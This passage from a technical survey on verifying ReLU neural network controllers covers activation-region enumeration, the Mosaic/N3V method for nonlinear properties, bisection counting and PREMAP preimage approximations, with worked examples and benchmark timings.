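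The early check made no clear difference on HorizontalCAS, an open-source system similar to ACAS Xu with 300 ReLUs per network. Of the 45 networks, 11 violated at least one of three properties. Computing the unsafe sets throughout a repair took between 3 and 62 seconds per network, about the same as without the check. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the short computation times.

The check did help on a simulated rocket lander, whose controller has nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. It made the computation 4.7 times faster on average and cut peak memory from 36–49 GB to 13–17 GB. The controller's outputs pass through a final tanh function, which is not piecewise linear. The analysis could stop just before the tanh because the properties depend only on the signs of two outputs, which tanh does not change.

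### Listing every activation region in parallel

Listing all activation regions takes longer than listing only the unsafe ones, but the full list can be reused to check other properties. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a program can use every region and its affine function to check whether any input to a control policy leads to a forbidden action.

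Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, divide the job among 99 worker processes. The first layer's ReLUs cut the input space into cells, and the later layers cut each cell further. What happens in one first-layer cell has no effect on the others, so the workers don't need to communicate with each other:

1. A master process puts every possible on/off pattern of the first layer into a queue.
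2. A free worker takes a pattern and solves a linear program to find an input that has it. If there is none, the worker takes the next pattern.
3. If there is one, the worker goes through the later layers. It adds one hyperplane at a time and tests whether the hyperplane cuts the current cell. A known point in the cell already shows that one side is occupied, so only the other side needs a linear program.
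4. The worker returns all the complete patterns it found, and the master process merges the lists.

The queue matters because some tasks take much longer than others. In one network, tasks took 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Cells with more active first-layer ReLUs tended to split into more pieces later. If each worker had received a fixed share of the tasks at the start, some would have finished long before others. On the smallest networks, the parallel version was about 100 times faster than a single process. The largest networks had only 30 ReLUs but more than 100 million regions.

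These were image classifiers with at least 196 inputs, and the timed networks had at most 15 ReLUs in the first layer. In such networks nearly every first-layer activation pattern occurs, so it makes sense to try them all. Controllers usually have few inputs and wide layers, which makes trying every pattern infeasible. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 ReLUs in its first layer, which gives 2^50 (about 10^15) patterns. But 50 hyperplanes can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 cells, so almost all of those patterns match no input.

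Drammis and colleagues sketch two alternatives for this case but did not implement them. In one, several processes find the first-layer cells in parallel by moving from neighbor to neighbor. In the other, a single process adds hyperplanes until there is one partial pattern for each worker, then hands out the patterns.

### Shared borders, thin regions and rounding

By definition, every input belongs to exactly one activation region. But linear programs usually use non-strict inequalities, so in practice neighboring polytopes both include their shared border. This overlap leaves no input uncovered and doesn't affect the total volume, because the border has zero volume. Both affine functions give the same value on the border because the network's output is continuous.

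An unsafe input on the border between two regions can keep the find-and-exclude loop from ending. In the example network, the unsafe input (0.9, 0.9) lies on the border between the top and right triangles. The argument of the second ReLU is zero there, which counts as off, so the input has the top triangle's pattern. If the verifier accepts only non-strict inequalities, it can exclude the inside of the top triangle but not its border. It may then keep returning (0.9, 0.9), and the program will list the top triangle each time. To avoid this, the program can detect the repeated pattern and switch the second ReLU to on, which leads to the right triangle. It can also exclude slightly more than the polytope, but this leaves a thin strip of the neighboring region unsearched.

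Borders can also change the number of regions listed. If the limit in the example is 1 instead of 0.5, the unsafe set is the right-hand edge of the square. If the verifier first returns (1, 0.5), excluding the right triangle with its border removes the whole edge, so the list has one region. If the verifier first returns the corners (1, 1) and (1, 0), the program lists the top and bottom triangles before it reaches the right one. The list then has three regions, though both lists cover the unsafe set.

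The unsafe parts in this case have no area, so a tool that drops regions without volume, perhaps to keep its list short, would drop all of them and wrongly report that the network is safe. Jouret and colleagues calculate the center of the largest ball that fits inside each polytope, to get a point well away from the borders. If that ball has radius zero, the polytope has no volume, and a program can label it as thin and still keep it on the list.

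Rounding is a more serious problem, because the completeness arguments depend on exact arithmetic. Linear-program solvers generally accept an inequality that fails by less than a small tolerance, and they can wrongly report that a very thin set is empty. If a solver wrongly reports that a ReLU cannot switch on, path enumeration loses that branch and every region that later layers would have cut from it. A program can guard against this by splitting the set whenever the calculated bound is within a chosen margin of zero. This may add empty regions, but it won't lose real ones if the margin is larger than the error.

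A region listed by mistake is fairly easy to catch by running the network on a point inside it, but a missing region is harder to notice. When a program lists all activation regions and there are only a few inputs, one check is to add up the regions' volumes, which should equal the volume of the input set, but a thin missing region would barely change the total. Another check is to compare the results of different tools. NNV and nnenum counted exactly the same number of paths on property 9, which makes frequent rounding errors unlikely there, but both use star sets and linear programs, so they could share a mistake.

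The deployed network also rounds, possibly at a lower precision than the verifier, so it could still produce an unsafe output for an input just outside a listed region. Engineers can allow for this by tightening the limit slightly, for example by listing all inputs with y ≥ 0.49 when the real limit is 0.5.

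## Properties with nonlinear physics

The methods in the previous section rely on linear properties, which cut an activation region along a flat face, but the cruise-control invariant, 2Bp ≥ v², cuts it along a parabola. The result is generally not a polytope, so a star set cannot represent it exactly and solving a linear program cannot determine whether it is empty.

The condition on the controller's action is harder still. For most accelerations a, it includes 2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)². Expanding the right-hand side gives the term 2Tva, which multiplies an input, v, by the network's output, a. Properties derived from vehicle physics usually contain terms like these.

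### What ordinary verifiers accept

The logical form of the property is also a problem. The cruise-control query is a search for a state in the invariant where the network does not brake fully, does not idle with enough room, and does not choose any other permitted acceleration. This condition is an "and" of several "or"s. According to Teuber and colleagues, ordinary verifiers instead take one list of input inequalities that must all hold and a set of alternatives for the output, each also a list of inequalities. A program can rewrite any formula as a set of alternatives, but each two-way choice can double their number, so 20 choices can produce more than a million.

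Some benchmark designers get around these limits by changing the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe three examples from the 2025 competition:

- A power-grid benchmark adds the grid's equations, with their sines, cosines and squares, to the network as extra layers.
- In an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers pass the inputs through the network to make them available as outputs.
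- A drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them.

A network with sines or squares in its layers is no longer piecewise linear, so the exact methods of the previous section don't apply to it. A proof about the imitation drone holds for the real equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the imitation and those equations.

The standard query format is now less of an obstacle. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues wrote that the common specification language supports neither nonlinear arithmetic nor arbitrary logical structure. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the language whose grammar allows products and nested "and"s and "or"s. An engineer can therefore write a braking-distance property in the standard format, but still needs a solver that can check it.

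Another option is to replace the curve with straight lines by hand, but this can give wrong answers. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, which accepts only linear constraints. To have any chance of a proof, they had to leave out states close to the edge of the invariant, where the network was most likely to fail. With one choice of settings, NNV then reported a cruise-control network as verified for gaps between 2 and 3, although the network had known counterexamples.

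### Mosaic, step by step

Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, uses straight lines to narrow the search but keeps the exact constraint for a final check. It works for piecewise-linear networks and for polynomial properties, meaning those built from sums and products, with any combination of "and" and "or". The tool that implements it, called N3V in the 2024 paper and NCubeV in later work, supports ReLU networks.

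The example network can show all four steps if we give it a curved limit. Suppose an input is now unsafe when

y ≥ x1² + 0.1

with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 as before.

**1. Add straight-line bounds.** For each nonlinear constraint, the program calculates two linear bounds that are valid over the given input and output ranges. Every point that satisfies the constraint also satisfies the outer bound, and every point that satisfies the inner bound also satisfies the constraint. In the example, the line x1 − 0.25 touches the curve x1² at x1 = 0.5 and lies below it everywhere else, so y ≥ x1 − 0.15 is an outer bound. The line x1 lies on or above the curve between 0 and 1, so y ≥ x1 + 0.1 is an inner bound.

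The program adds these bounds to the property as two implications, "constraint implies outer bound" and "inner bound implies constraint", and keeps the original constraint. Both implications are always true within the ranges, so they don't change the property's meaning.

The program calculates the bounds with an existing algorithm called OVERT, which can divide a curve into several straight pieces. For cruise control with B = 100, Teuber and colleagues give a two-piece inner bound in which a gap of 12.5 is enough for closing speeds up to 50, and a gap of 50 is enough for speeds up to 100.

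**2. Cutting up the input space.** The program then turns the property into queries that an ordinary verifier accepts. A SAT solver, which works only with true and false, treats each inequality as a variable and proposes a combination that makes the whole formula true. An arithmetic solver then rejects any combination whose inequalities can't all hold at once, such as one containing both x1 < 0.3 and x1 > 0.7.

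Mosaic fixes the linear input inequalities, which define one piece of the input space, and then collects all the output alternatives for that piece into a single verifier query. No two pieces overlap, because at least one inequality holds in one and fails in the other. Path enumeration, the standard approach, would send each surviving combination to the verifier separately. Many combinations have the same input inequalities and differ only in the outputs, so it would send the same inputs through the network repeatedly.

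In the example, the outer bound is a single line, so there is one piece, the whole square, and one query.

**3. List the regions for each query.** The verifier receives only the linear part of each query and lists the counterexample regions, either by path enumeration or with the find-and-exclude loop. The linear part is weaker than the real property, so the list includes every region that contains a real violation. It may also include spurious regions, where some inputs satisfy the linear query but none violates the real property.

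**4. The program tests each region against the original nonlinear formula.** It replaces the network in the formula with the region's affine function, then uses an SMT solver to check whether any input in the region satisfies the result. Teuber and colleagues call this step the filter.

In the example, the linear query finds inputs in all four triangles, and the filter rejects two of them:

| Triangle | Output y | Linear query, y ≥ x1 − 0.15 | Real condition, y ≥ x1² + 0.1 | Result |
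|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 ≥ 0.85 | (x1 − 1)² ≤ −0.1, impossible | Spurious |
| Top | x1 + x2 − 1 | x2 ≥ 0.85 | Holds at (0.5, 1) | Unsafe |
| Bottom | x1 − x2 | x2 ≤ 0.15 | Holds at (0.5, 0) | Unsafe |
| Left | 0 | x1 ≤ 0.15 | x1² ≤ −0.1, impossible | Spurious |

Like nnenum, the algorithm printed in the paper stops at the first real violation. A full enumeration has to continue until it has tested every region of every query.

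The exact unsafe part of each listed region has curved edges. In the top triangle, it is the cap above the parabola x2 = x1² − x1 + 1.1, with an area of about 0.077, compared with 0.25 for the whole triangle. The program can write down the formula for this cap immediately, but measuring its area requires integration or sampling, because adding up polytope volumes no longer works.

### How many queries the second step saves

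Teuber and colleagues counted the combinations of linear inequalities that are logically possible for each property, before any arithmetic check. This count is an upper limit on how many combinations a simple rewriting program might have to process. They also counted the combinations that pass the arithmetic check and the queries left after grouping. The aircraft properties below are named after the previous advisory.

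| Property | Logically possible combinations | Arithmetically possible | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Do not climb | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 18.2 trillion | 76,000 | 21,800 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

In the largest case, the arithmetic check cuts 39 trillion combinations to 66,700, and grouping those by input piece leaves 19,000 queries, a further reduction by a factor of about 3.5. A program without grouping would also have to discard impossible combinations, so this factor is probably a fairer measure of what grouping adds than the total reduction. The arithmetic check took only 78,500 solver calls, because the SAT solver uses each failure to rule out many other combinations at once.

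The aircraft properties have so many combinations partly because the network issues the advisory with the highest score. A direct encoding compares the scores in pairs, so the SAT solver could go through every ranking. Nine advisories can be ranked in 362,880 ways, but the property depends only on which one comes first. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a single condition for "this output is the largest", which leaves nine cases.

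### Why the filter makes the method complete

Straight-line bounds alone give a sound method, because if the linear queries have no counterexamples, neither does the real property. If they do have counterexamples, the property may still hold, since all of them could be spurious. Tighter bounds do not always settle the question. If a network's output touches the limit at some point without crossing it, any approximation with a gap at that point will produce a possible violation.

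The filter gives an exact answer for each region. The affine function equals the network everywhere in the region, so substituting it introduces no error, and algorithms exist that decide any polynomial formula over the real numbers. The number of regions is finite, so the procedure ends with a definite answer, at least if the solver has unlimited time.

For the network whose previous advisory is "do not climb", the linear bounds left only spurious counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues could prove the network safe only because the filter rejected all of them. They conclude that the earlier approach by Julian and colleagues, which relies on linear approximations, is not enough to prove this network safe.

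The filter is practical because its formula has at most as many unknowns as the network has inputs. For cruise control, the unknowns are the gap and the relative speed, whether the network has 100 ReLUs or 10,000. The number of unknowns matters most because the running time of the standard exact algorithm can grow doubly exponentially with it. The formula also includes the linear inequalities that define the region, and a larger network can produce more of those, so Teuber and colleagues' statement that the formula's size doesn't depend on the network is true only of the unknowns and the nonlinear constraints.

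The worst-case running times show how much this helps. For a property with M inequalities and a network with N ReLUs and I inputs, they are of the order of

- 2^(M + N + 2^I) for Mosaic;
- 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) for an exact solver that receives the whole network as a formula.

The larger of the two cruise-control networks in the next table has 256 ReLUs and two inputs, so N + 2^I is 260, while 2^(N + I) has 78 digits. Mosaic's worst case is still exponential in the number of ReLUs, because the network can have exponentially many regions and the filter has to test each one that the verifier reports.

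### Cruise-control run times

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four. They later retrained the larger one to remove most of its violations. They analyzed all three networks on a laptop processor, both without approximation and with three OVERT settings, where a higher N is meant to give tighter bounds. The last column gives the number of spurious regions the filter rejected for the larger network before retraining.

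| Approximation | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained | Spurious regions (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| N = 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| N = 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| N = 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The coarsest approximation is clearly better than none. For the larger network, it removed two thirds of the spurious regions and cut the run time by more than half. The results show no other consistent pattern. N = 2 was the slowest setting for the larger network and the fastest for its retrained version. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 87 and 300 seconds is probably real.

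Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. One is that a finer approximation divides the input space into more pieces, which means more queries. The example network shows how this can cancel out the benefit. Suppose we replace the single line with two, one touching the curve at x1 = 0.25 and used for x1 ≤ 0.5, the other touching it at x1 = 0.75 and used for larger x1. The outer bound is now tight enough to exclude the left and right triangles, so no spurious regions remain. But there are now two queries instead of one. The top and bottom triangles each contain violations on both sides of x1 = 0.5, so the verifier reports each triangle twice, and the filter still has four regions to test.

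The example also shows that the length of the list can depend on the approximation. Unless the program merges entries with the same on/off pattern, it may count one activation region several times.

The other suspected cause is that a higher N doesn't always give tighter bounds. OVERT's bounds can contain the maximum of two linear functions, which is not linear. When several variables are involved, Mosaic replaces the maximum with a single linear function that is never smaller. For example, the maximum of x and −x between −1 and 1 becomes the constant 1, although the true value at x = 0 is 0. A bound with more pieces can need more of these replacements, and the error they add may outweigh the gain from the extra pieces.

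Both causes seem to play a part for the larger network. At N = 2, the filter rejected almost as many spurious regions as with no approximation, so the bounds must have been poor where it mattered. At N = 3, it rejected the fewest, but the run took longer than at N = 1, probably because of the extra queries. Building the queries cannot explain most of the 300 seconds at N = 2, because the smaller network's entire analysis took only 53 seconds at the same setting. An engineer who has to analyze many similar networks could try N = 1 first and test the other settings on one of them.

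### Comparison with general SMT solvers

An SMT solver can in principle answer the whole question alone if it receives the network as a formula along with the property. Teuber and colleagues tried this with six programs, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Program | Larger network (unsafe) | Retrained network (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | No answer in 12 hours | No answer in 12 hours |
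| Z3 | "Unknown" after 510 s | "Unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "Unknown" after 2,550 s | "Unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N3V | Unsafe, 87 s | Safe, 124 s |

(The retrained network still failed at very small gaps, and "safe" refers to the states outside that area.)

None of the six programs returned an answer for either network, although for the unsafe one they only had to find a single counterexample. N3V listed all the unsafe regions in 87 seconds. It uses Z3 internally, so a solver that fails on the whole network can still handle the small formulas for individual regions. Teuber and colleagues also tested an older technique from collision avoidance, which encloses the nonlinear property in boxes and gives Z3 the resulting linear problem. This technique had not finished on the larger network after 50 hours.

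### When the filter runs out of time

The filter's formulas are small, but some are still too hard to solve quickly. A practical tool therefore sets a time limit for each region. If the solver reaches the limit, the tool keeps the region and marks it as potentially unsafe. The list still covers the whole unsafe set, because the tool discards a region only after the solver has proved that it contains no violation. But some of the regions marked potentially unsafe may contain no violation either. If every remaining region is only potentially unsafe, the tool has not determined whether the network is safe.

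Teuber and colleagues studied an airship that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained controller flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. With a limit of four seconds per region, N3V took 4.1 hours to list all potentially unsafe regions, and it confirmed counterexamples in 72 of them. The violations lead to a crash only after rare sequences of gusts, so the tests missed them.

The paper's main text describes this controller as provably unsafe in large parts of the input space. The appendix makes the weaker claim that its actions are potentially unsafe in large parts of the space, which fits the method better. Only the 72 confirmed regions are certain to contain violations, and even those may be mostly safe.

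An engineer can shorten the list of undecided regions by rerunning the solver on them with a longer time limit. Sampling may also help, because a single input that violates the original formula confirms a region, but it cannot show that a region is spurious.

### Other tools for nonlinear properties

Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV again in their 2025 highway study to list all counterexample regions of two networks. Their property compares the positions at which two cars would stop, so it contains the squares of both speeds. It is simpler than the cruise-control property in one respect: the network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating, so its outputs appear only in linear comparisons and only the inputs are squared. But the formula derived from the proof also contained accelerations and clock times that the network does not receive. Before running NCubeV, Prebet and colleagues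 removed these variables and proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter formula was equivalent under their assumptions about the software around the network.

A newer bounding method may improve Mosaic's first step. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) introduces a way to bound nonlinear functions of several variables as tightly as the user wants, and its algorithm outperformed a tool based on OVERT on a set of control benchmarks. The algorithm calculates which states a system can reach and does not list unsafe inputs, but Mosaic only needs valid linear bounds, so it could probably use this method's bounds instead of OVERT's.

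The main alternative for nonlinear properties is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how to combine the network, the equations of motion and the property into one function F that must be positive. For a cruise-control action, F could be 2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) − (v + aT)², with the network's output in place of a. The tool calculates a linear lower bound for F over a box of inputs. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the box is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

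This approach covers more kinds of physics than Mosaic because F can contain sines and other non-polynomial functions. It is less exact where F is zero or very close to it, because the bounds may never become tight enough. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance for such points in their stability example. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", not a list of regions.

Of these tools, only N3V/NCubeV lists the exact activation regions that violate a nonlinear property. A program that splits boxes could produce a list that covers the unsafe set if it kept every box it failed to prove safe.

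## Covering the unsafe set with boxes and polytopes

A program can split the input space into boxes without locating the activation regions. It tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and splits the box if it can prove neither. The boxes proved unsafe lie inside the unsafe set, and together with the undecided boxes they cover it. The program can therefore stop at any time and still give a guaranteed answer. Boxes fit slanted borders badly, though. Polytopes fit such borders better, and calculating the polytopes from linear bounds on the network takes little computation.

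### Exact counting by bisection

Marzari and colleagues calculate the exact violation rate with two verifier queries per box. Starting with the whole input set, the program does the following:

1. It searches the box for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the box is safe.
2. Otherwise, it searches for an input that satisfies the property. If there is none, the whole box is unsafe, and the program adds its size to the total.
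3. If both searches succeed, it cuts the box in half and repeats the steps for each half.

The second query is the first one with the output condition negated, so any sound and complete verifier can answer both. An incomplete verifier can make the count too high. On a grid, the procedure ends at the latest when each box contains a single point. The paper only adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes, but a program that also saves the boxes enumerates the unsafe set.

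Marzari and colleagues timed the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Three networks with two inputs took 196, 210 and 234 minutes. Four networks with five or ten inputs had not finished after 24 hours, nor had any of the 34 ACAS Xu networks tested on property 2. Among the two-input networks, the slowest had the lowest violation rate, 20.8%. This is plausible because the program splits only boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs, so the work depends on the length of the border between the safe and unsafe regions, not the unsafe area.

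Three hours is a long time for a network this small. With two inputs, it can have at most 279,841 activation regions, and nnenum would process that many in a little over a minute at the speed it reached on ACAS Xu. Bisection is slower because each box needs up to two complete verification runs. The counting problem is also hard in theory (#P-complete; see "What a full enumeration costs").

### The example network in boxes

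In the example network, an input is unsafe when y ≥ 0.5, and the unsafe set has an area of 5/16. Suppose inputs on a cut belong to the box to its right or above it.

The first cut, at x1 = 0.5, leaves a left half that is entirely safe. The second, at x1 = 0.75, separates off a strip on the right that is entirely unsafe. This single box has an area of 1/4, which is 80% of the unsafe area. The program then cuts the remaining strip, from x1 = 0.5 to 0.75, into four squares. The middle two are safe. The top and bottom squares each contain a diagonal border between safe and unsafe inputs.

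The program has used 19 queries so far, and two boxes are still undecided. The find-and-exclude loop needed only four queries, although its exclusions made the later ones harder.

Suppose that each further round cuts both sides of every undecided box in half. One of the four new boxes is then safe, one is unsafe, and the diagonal crosses the other two. The number of undecided boxes doubles, and the uncovered unsafe area halves:

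| Further rounds | Undecided boxes | Unsafe boxes | Unsafe area covered | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 25% and 37.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 90% | 28.1% and 34.4% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 95% | 29.7% and 32.8% |
| 5 | 64 | 63 | 99.4% | 31.05% and 31.45% |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 99.98% | 31.24% and 31.26% |

With continuous inputs, the coverage never reaches 100%, because the diagonals always cross some boxes. Path enumeration describes the same set exactly with three polytopes.

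The example is also unusually easy because the vertical edge of the unsafe set falls exactly on a cut. If the limit were 0.52 instead of 0.5, the edge would lie at x1 = 0.76. Repeated halving never produces a cut there, so this edge, too, would run through more and more undecided boxes.

### How the number of boxes grows with the inputs

With d inputs, the border between safe and unsafe inputs usually has d − 1 dimensions. After k rounds, the boxes are 2^k times narrower than the input set in every direction, and the border crosses roughly

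2^((d−1)k)

of them. Each box has 2^(−dk) of the total volume, so the undecided boxes together have about 2^(−k). A round therefore halves the undecided volume whatever the number of inputs, but it multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2 for a network with two inputs and by 16 for one with five. Reducing the undecided volume to a thousandth takes ten rounds. That leaves about a thousand undecided boxes with two inputs and about 10^12 with five, which explains why the method finished on the first kind of network and not on the second.

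*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) gives a lower estimate of about 28 hours. It assumes five inputs, 12 splits on each and five seconds per box, for a total of 5 × 2^12 boxes. This estimate is probably far too low, because it adds the numbers of intervals for each input instead of multiplying them. Halving each of five inputs 12 times gives 2^60 boxes, and by the formula above about 2^48 of them would be undecided.

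The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that the border slants in every direction. If the output barely depends on one input, a program that chooses its cuts well can avoid splitting that input's range.

### Faster tests and running bounds

The same 2023 paper speeds up counting by replacing the two verifier queries with rough bounds on the network's output. Like α,β-CROWN, its tool, ProVe_SLR, calculates these bounds for each box and splits the box if they are inconclusive. It also identifies a box as entirely unsafe when every output within the bounds is forbidden. Rough bounds lead to more splits than exact queries do, but each test takes much less computation, and a graphics processor can test many boxes at once.

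Bounds on the rate may be enough for an engineer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a program that reports a lower and an upper bound after every round, like those in the last column of the table above. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of those proved safe. The program works on the most probable undecided boxes first, because settling those can tighten the bounds most.

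The method accepts any input distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box, so it can give common encounters between aircraft more weight than rare ones. The bounds are certain except for rounding errors, which the implementation does not control. In a robustness study on ACAS Xu, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool that divides the input space into polytopes. Boetius and colleagues also found the program much faster than ProVe_SLR.

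Large input ranges remain difficult. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu benchmark. The paper's own method finished and left less probability undecided than ProbStar, a competing tool, in a similar time. These results aren't comparable with others for property 2 because the paper defines the property differently. Under its definition, an input is unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, but in the original it is unsafe when that score is the highest.

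### Polytopes from linear bounds

The unsafe set is the preimage of the forbidden outputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, introduced a way to fill a preimage with polytopes guaranteed to lie inside it, which gives an inner approximation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extended the method to outer approximations, in which the polytopes are guaranteed to cover the preimage.

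Both start from linear bounds on each ReLU. If its argument z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The program carries these bounds through the layers and obtains one linear function that is never above the network's output and another that is never below it.

In the example network, both arguments range from −1 to 1 over the square. With α = 1, each ReLU is at least z and at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two ReLUs gives

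2·x1 − 1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 0.5

If the lower bound is at least 0.5, the output must be too. This happens when x1 ≥ 0.75, so one calculation finds the strip that holds 80% of the unsafe area. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, however, the lower bound is zero everywhere and the inner approximation is empty. The outer approximation consists of the inputs where the upper bound is at least 0.5, which at first is the whole square, so it rules nothing out.

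To improve the result, the program splits the square along a line where a ReLU switches. On each side of the line, that ReLU is linear and needs no bounds. The unsafe set covers 31.25% of the square:

| Splits so far | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% |
| First ReLU | 28.1% | 66.7% |
| Second ReLU, where the first is on | 31.25% | 50% |
| Second ReLU, where the first is off | 31.25% | 31.25% |

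The inner approximation is exact after two splits, and the outer one after three. An approximation made of boxes never becomes exact, because the sides of the boxes cannot line up with the diagonal boundaries.

For larger networks, PREMAP repeats three steps until the union of polytopes reaches a target volume:

1. It selects the piece where the polytope and the true preimage differ most in volume. It estimates both volumes by running the network on random inputs.
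2. It splits that piece, either by halving the range of one input or at the point where one ReLU switches.
3. It calculates a new polytope for each half and adjusts the α values to make inner polytopes as large as possible, or outer ones as small as possible.

For an input split, PREMAP tries splitting on each input and keeps the split that brings the polytopes closest to the preimage. For a ReLU split, it chooses the ReLU that divides the random inputs most evenly. An input split can settle many ReLUs at once, so it usually works better when there are few inputs. On a controller that balances a pole on a cart, input splitting needed 3 polytopes and 4.2 seconds to reach a target of 75%, while ReLU splitting needed 106 polytopes and 12.6 seconds. On a simulated lunar lander, input splitting needed fewer polytopes (36 instead of 134) but more time (35 seconds instead of 14), because testing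 every possible split takes time.

Random inputs only guide the search, so a bad sample cannot put a safe input into an inner approximation or leave an unsafe one out of an outer approximation. The coverage figures are less certain, because they compare the polytopes with an estimated preimage volume. A guaranteed violation rate requires the exact volume of each polytope, and the program can add these volumes because the polytopes don't overlap.

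### Inner and outer approximations answer different questions

An inner approximation of the unsafe set contains only unsafe inputs but may miss some, while an outer approximation contains every unsafe input but may also include safe ones.

| Question | Approximation of the unsafe set that can prove it |
|---|---|
| Is this input certainly unsafe? | Inner |
| Is this input certainly safe? | Outer |
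| Is the violation rate at least 1%? | Inner |
| Is the violation rate at most 1%? | Outer |
| Is the network safe everywhere? | Outer, if it is empty |

A fallback controller that must take over on every bad input needs an outer approximation of the unsafe set, which is the only kind that counts as exhaustive enumeration. An engineer who wants confirmed faults to study needs an inner approximation. In the box methods, the boxes proved unsafe form an inner approximation, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer one.

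The roles swap if the analyst approximates the safe set instead, because everything outside an inner approximation of the safe set is an outer approximation of the unsafe set. Zhang and colleagues write that outer approximations cannot verify a proportion, meaning the proportion of inputs with the desired output. An outer approximation may include inputs that give a different output, so its volume doesn't prove that the controller is right at least 90% of the time.

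Starting from the safe set can also be more convenient because PREMAP requires the chosen outputs to satisfy a single list of linear inequalities. If a VerticalCAS network must advise "clear of conflict", the permitted outputs meet this requirement, since the score for that advisory must be at least as high as each of the other eight. The forbidden outputs don't meet it, because any of the other eight scores could be the highest.

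Zhang and colleagues tested this case for encounters where the intruder is below and descending while one's own aircraft climbs or flies level. The two aircraft are moving apart, so "clear of conflict" is the correct advisory. In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found six polytopes, covering 90.8% of the inputs, in which the network gives this advisory. The violation rate is therefore at most 9.2%. The remaining inputs may include violations, but an inner approximation of the safe set cannot confirm any.

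### PREMAP on controllers

Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with an exact method on nine small VerticalCAS networks. The exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and returned 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. Its outer approximation, a single polytope 4% larger than the preimage, took about one second.

The comparison overstates how useful approximation is here, because the exact method was slow. Each network has one hidden layer of 21 ReLUs and three inputs that vary, so it has at most 1,562 activation regions. At nnenum's speed on ACAS Xu, path enumeration would go through all of them in less than a second. For networks this small, it is probably better to compute the exact answer.

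Approximation is more useful for larger controllers, which the exact method in the comparison could not handle. The table shows the widest input ranges tested. The inner approximation had to cover at least 75% of the preimage, and the outer one could be at most 25% larger than the preimage. In the "Dubinsrejoin" task, an aircraft has to join another in formation.

| Controller | Inputs | ReLUs | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
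|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 polytopes, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 11 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 97 polytopes, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 72 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 512 | 677 polytopes, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 42 s |

These are preimages of ordinary actions, such as pushing the cart left or firing the main engine, not of safety violations. The calculation would be the same for a forbidden action.

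PREMAP handled eight inputs in minutes, while bisection could not handle five in a day. One reason is that polytopes can follow slanted borders. Another is that the targets are loose. An inner approximation that meets its target may miss a quarter of the preimage, and up to a fifth of an outer approximation may lie outside the preimage. The number of polytopes in the inner approximation grew roughly in proportion to the target coverage for the cart, but rose steeply for Dubinsrejoin as the target approached 100%. The input ranges were also limited, and widening one of them from 0.2 to 0.6 on Dubinsrejoin raised the time for the inner approximation from 183 to 590 seconds.

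*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, PREMAP2, that makes ReLU splitting much faster. When choosing the next ReLU to split, PREMAP2 favors those with the loosest linear bounds, since splitting them removes the most error. After each split, it also tightens the bounds on the other ReLUs, including those in earlier layers, and it draws new random inputs when a piece has too few left.

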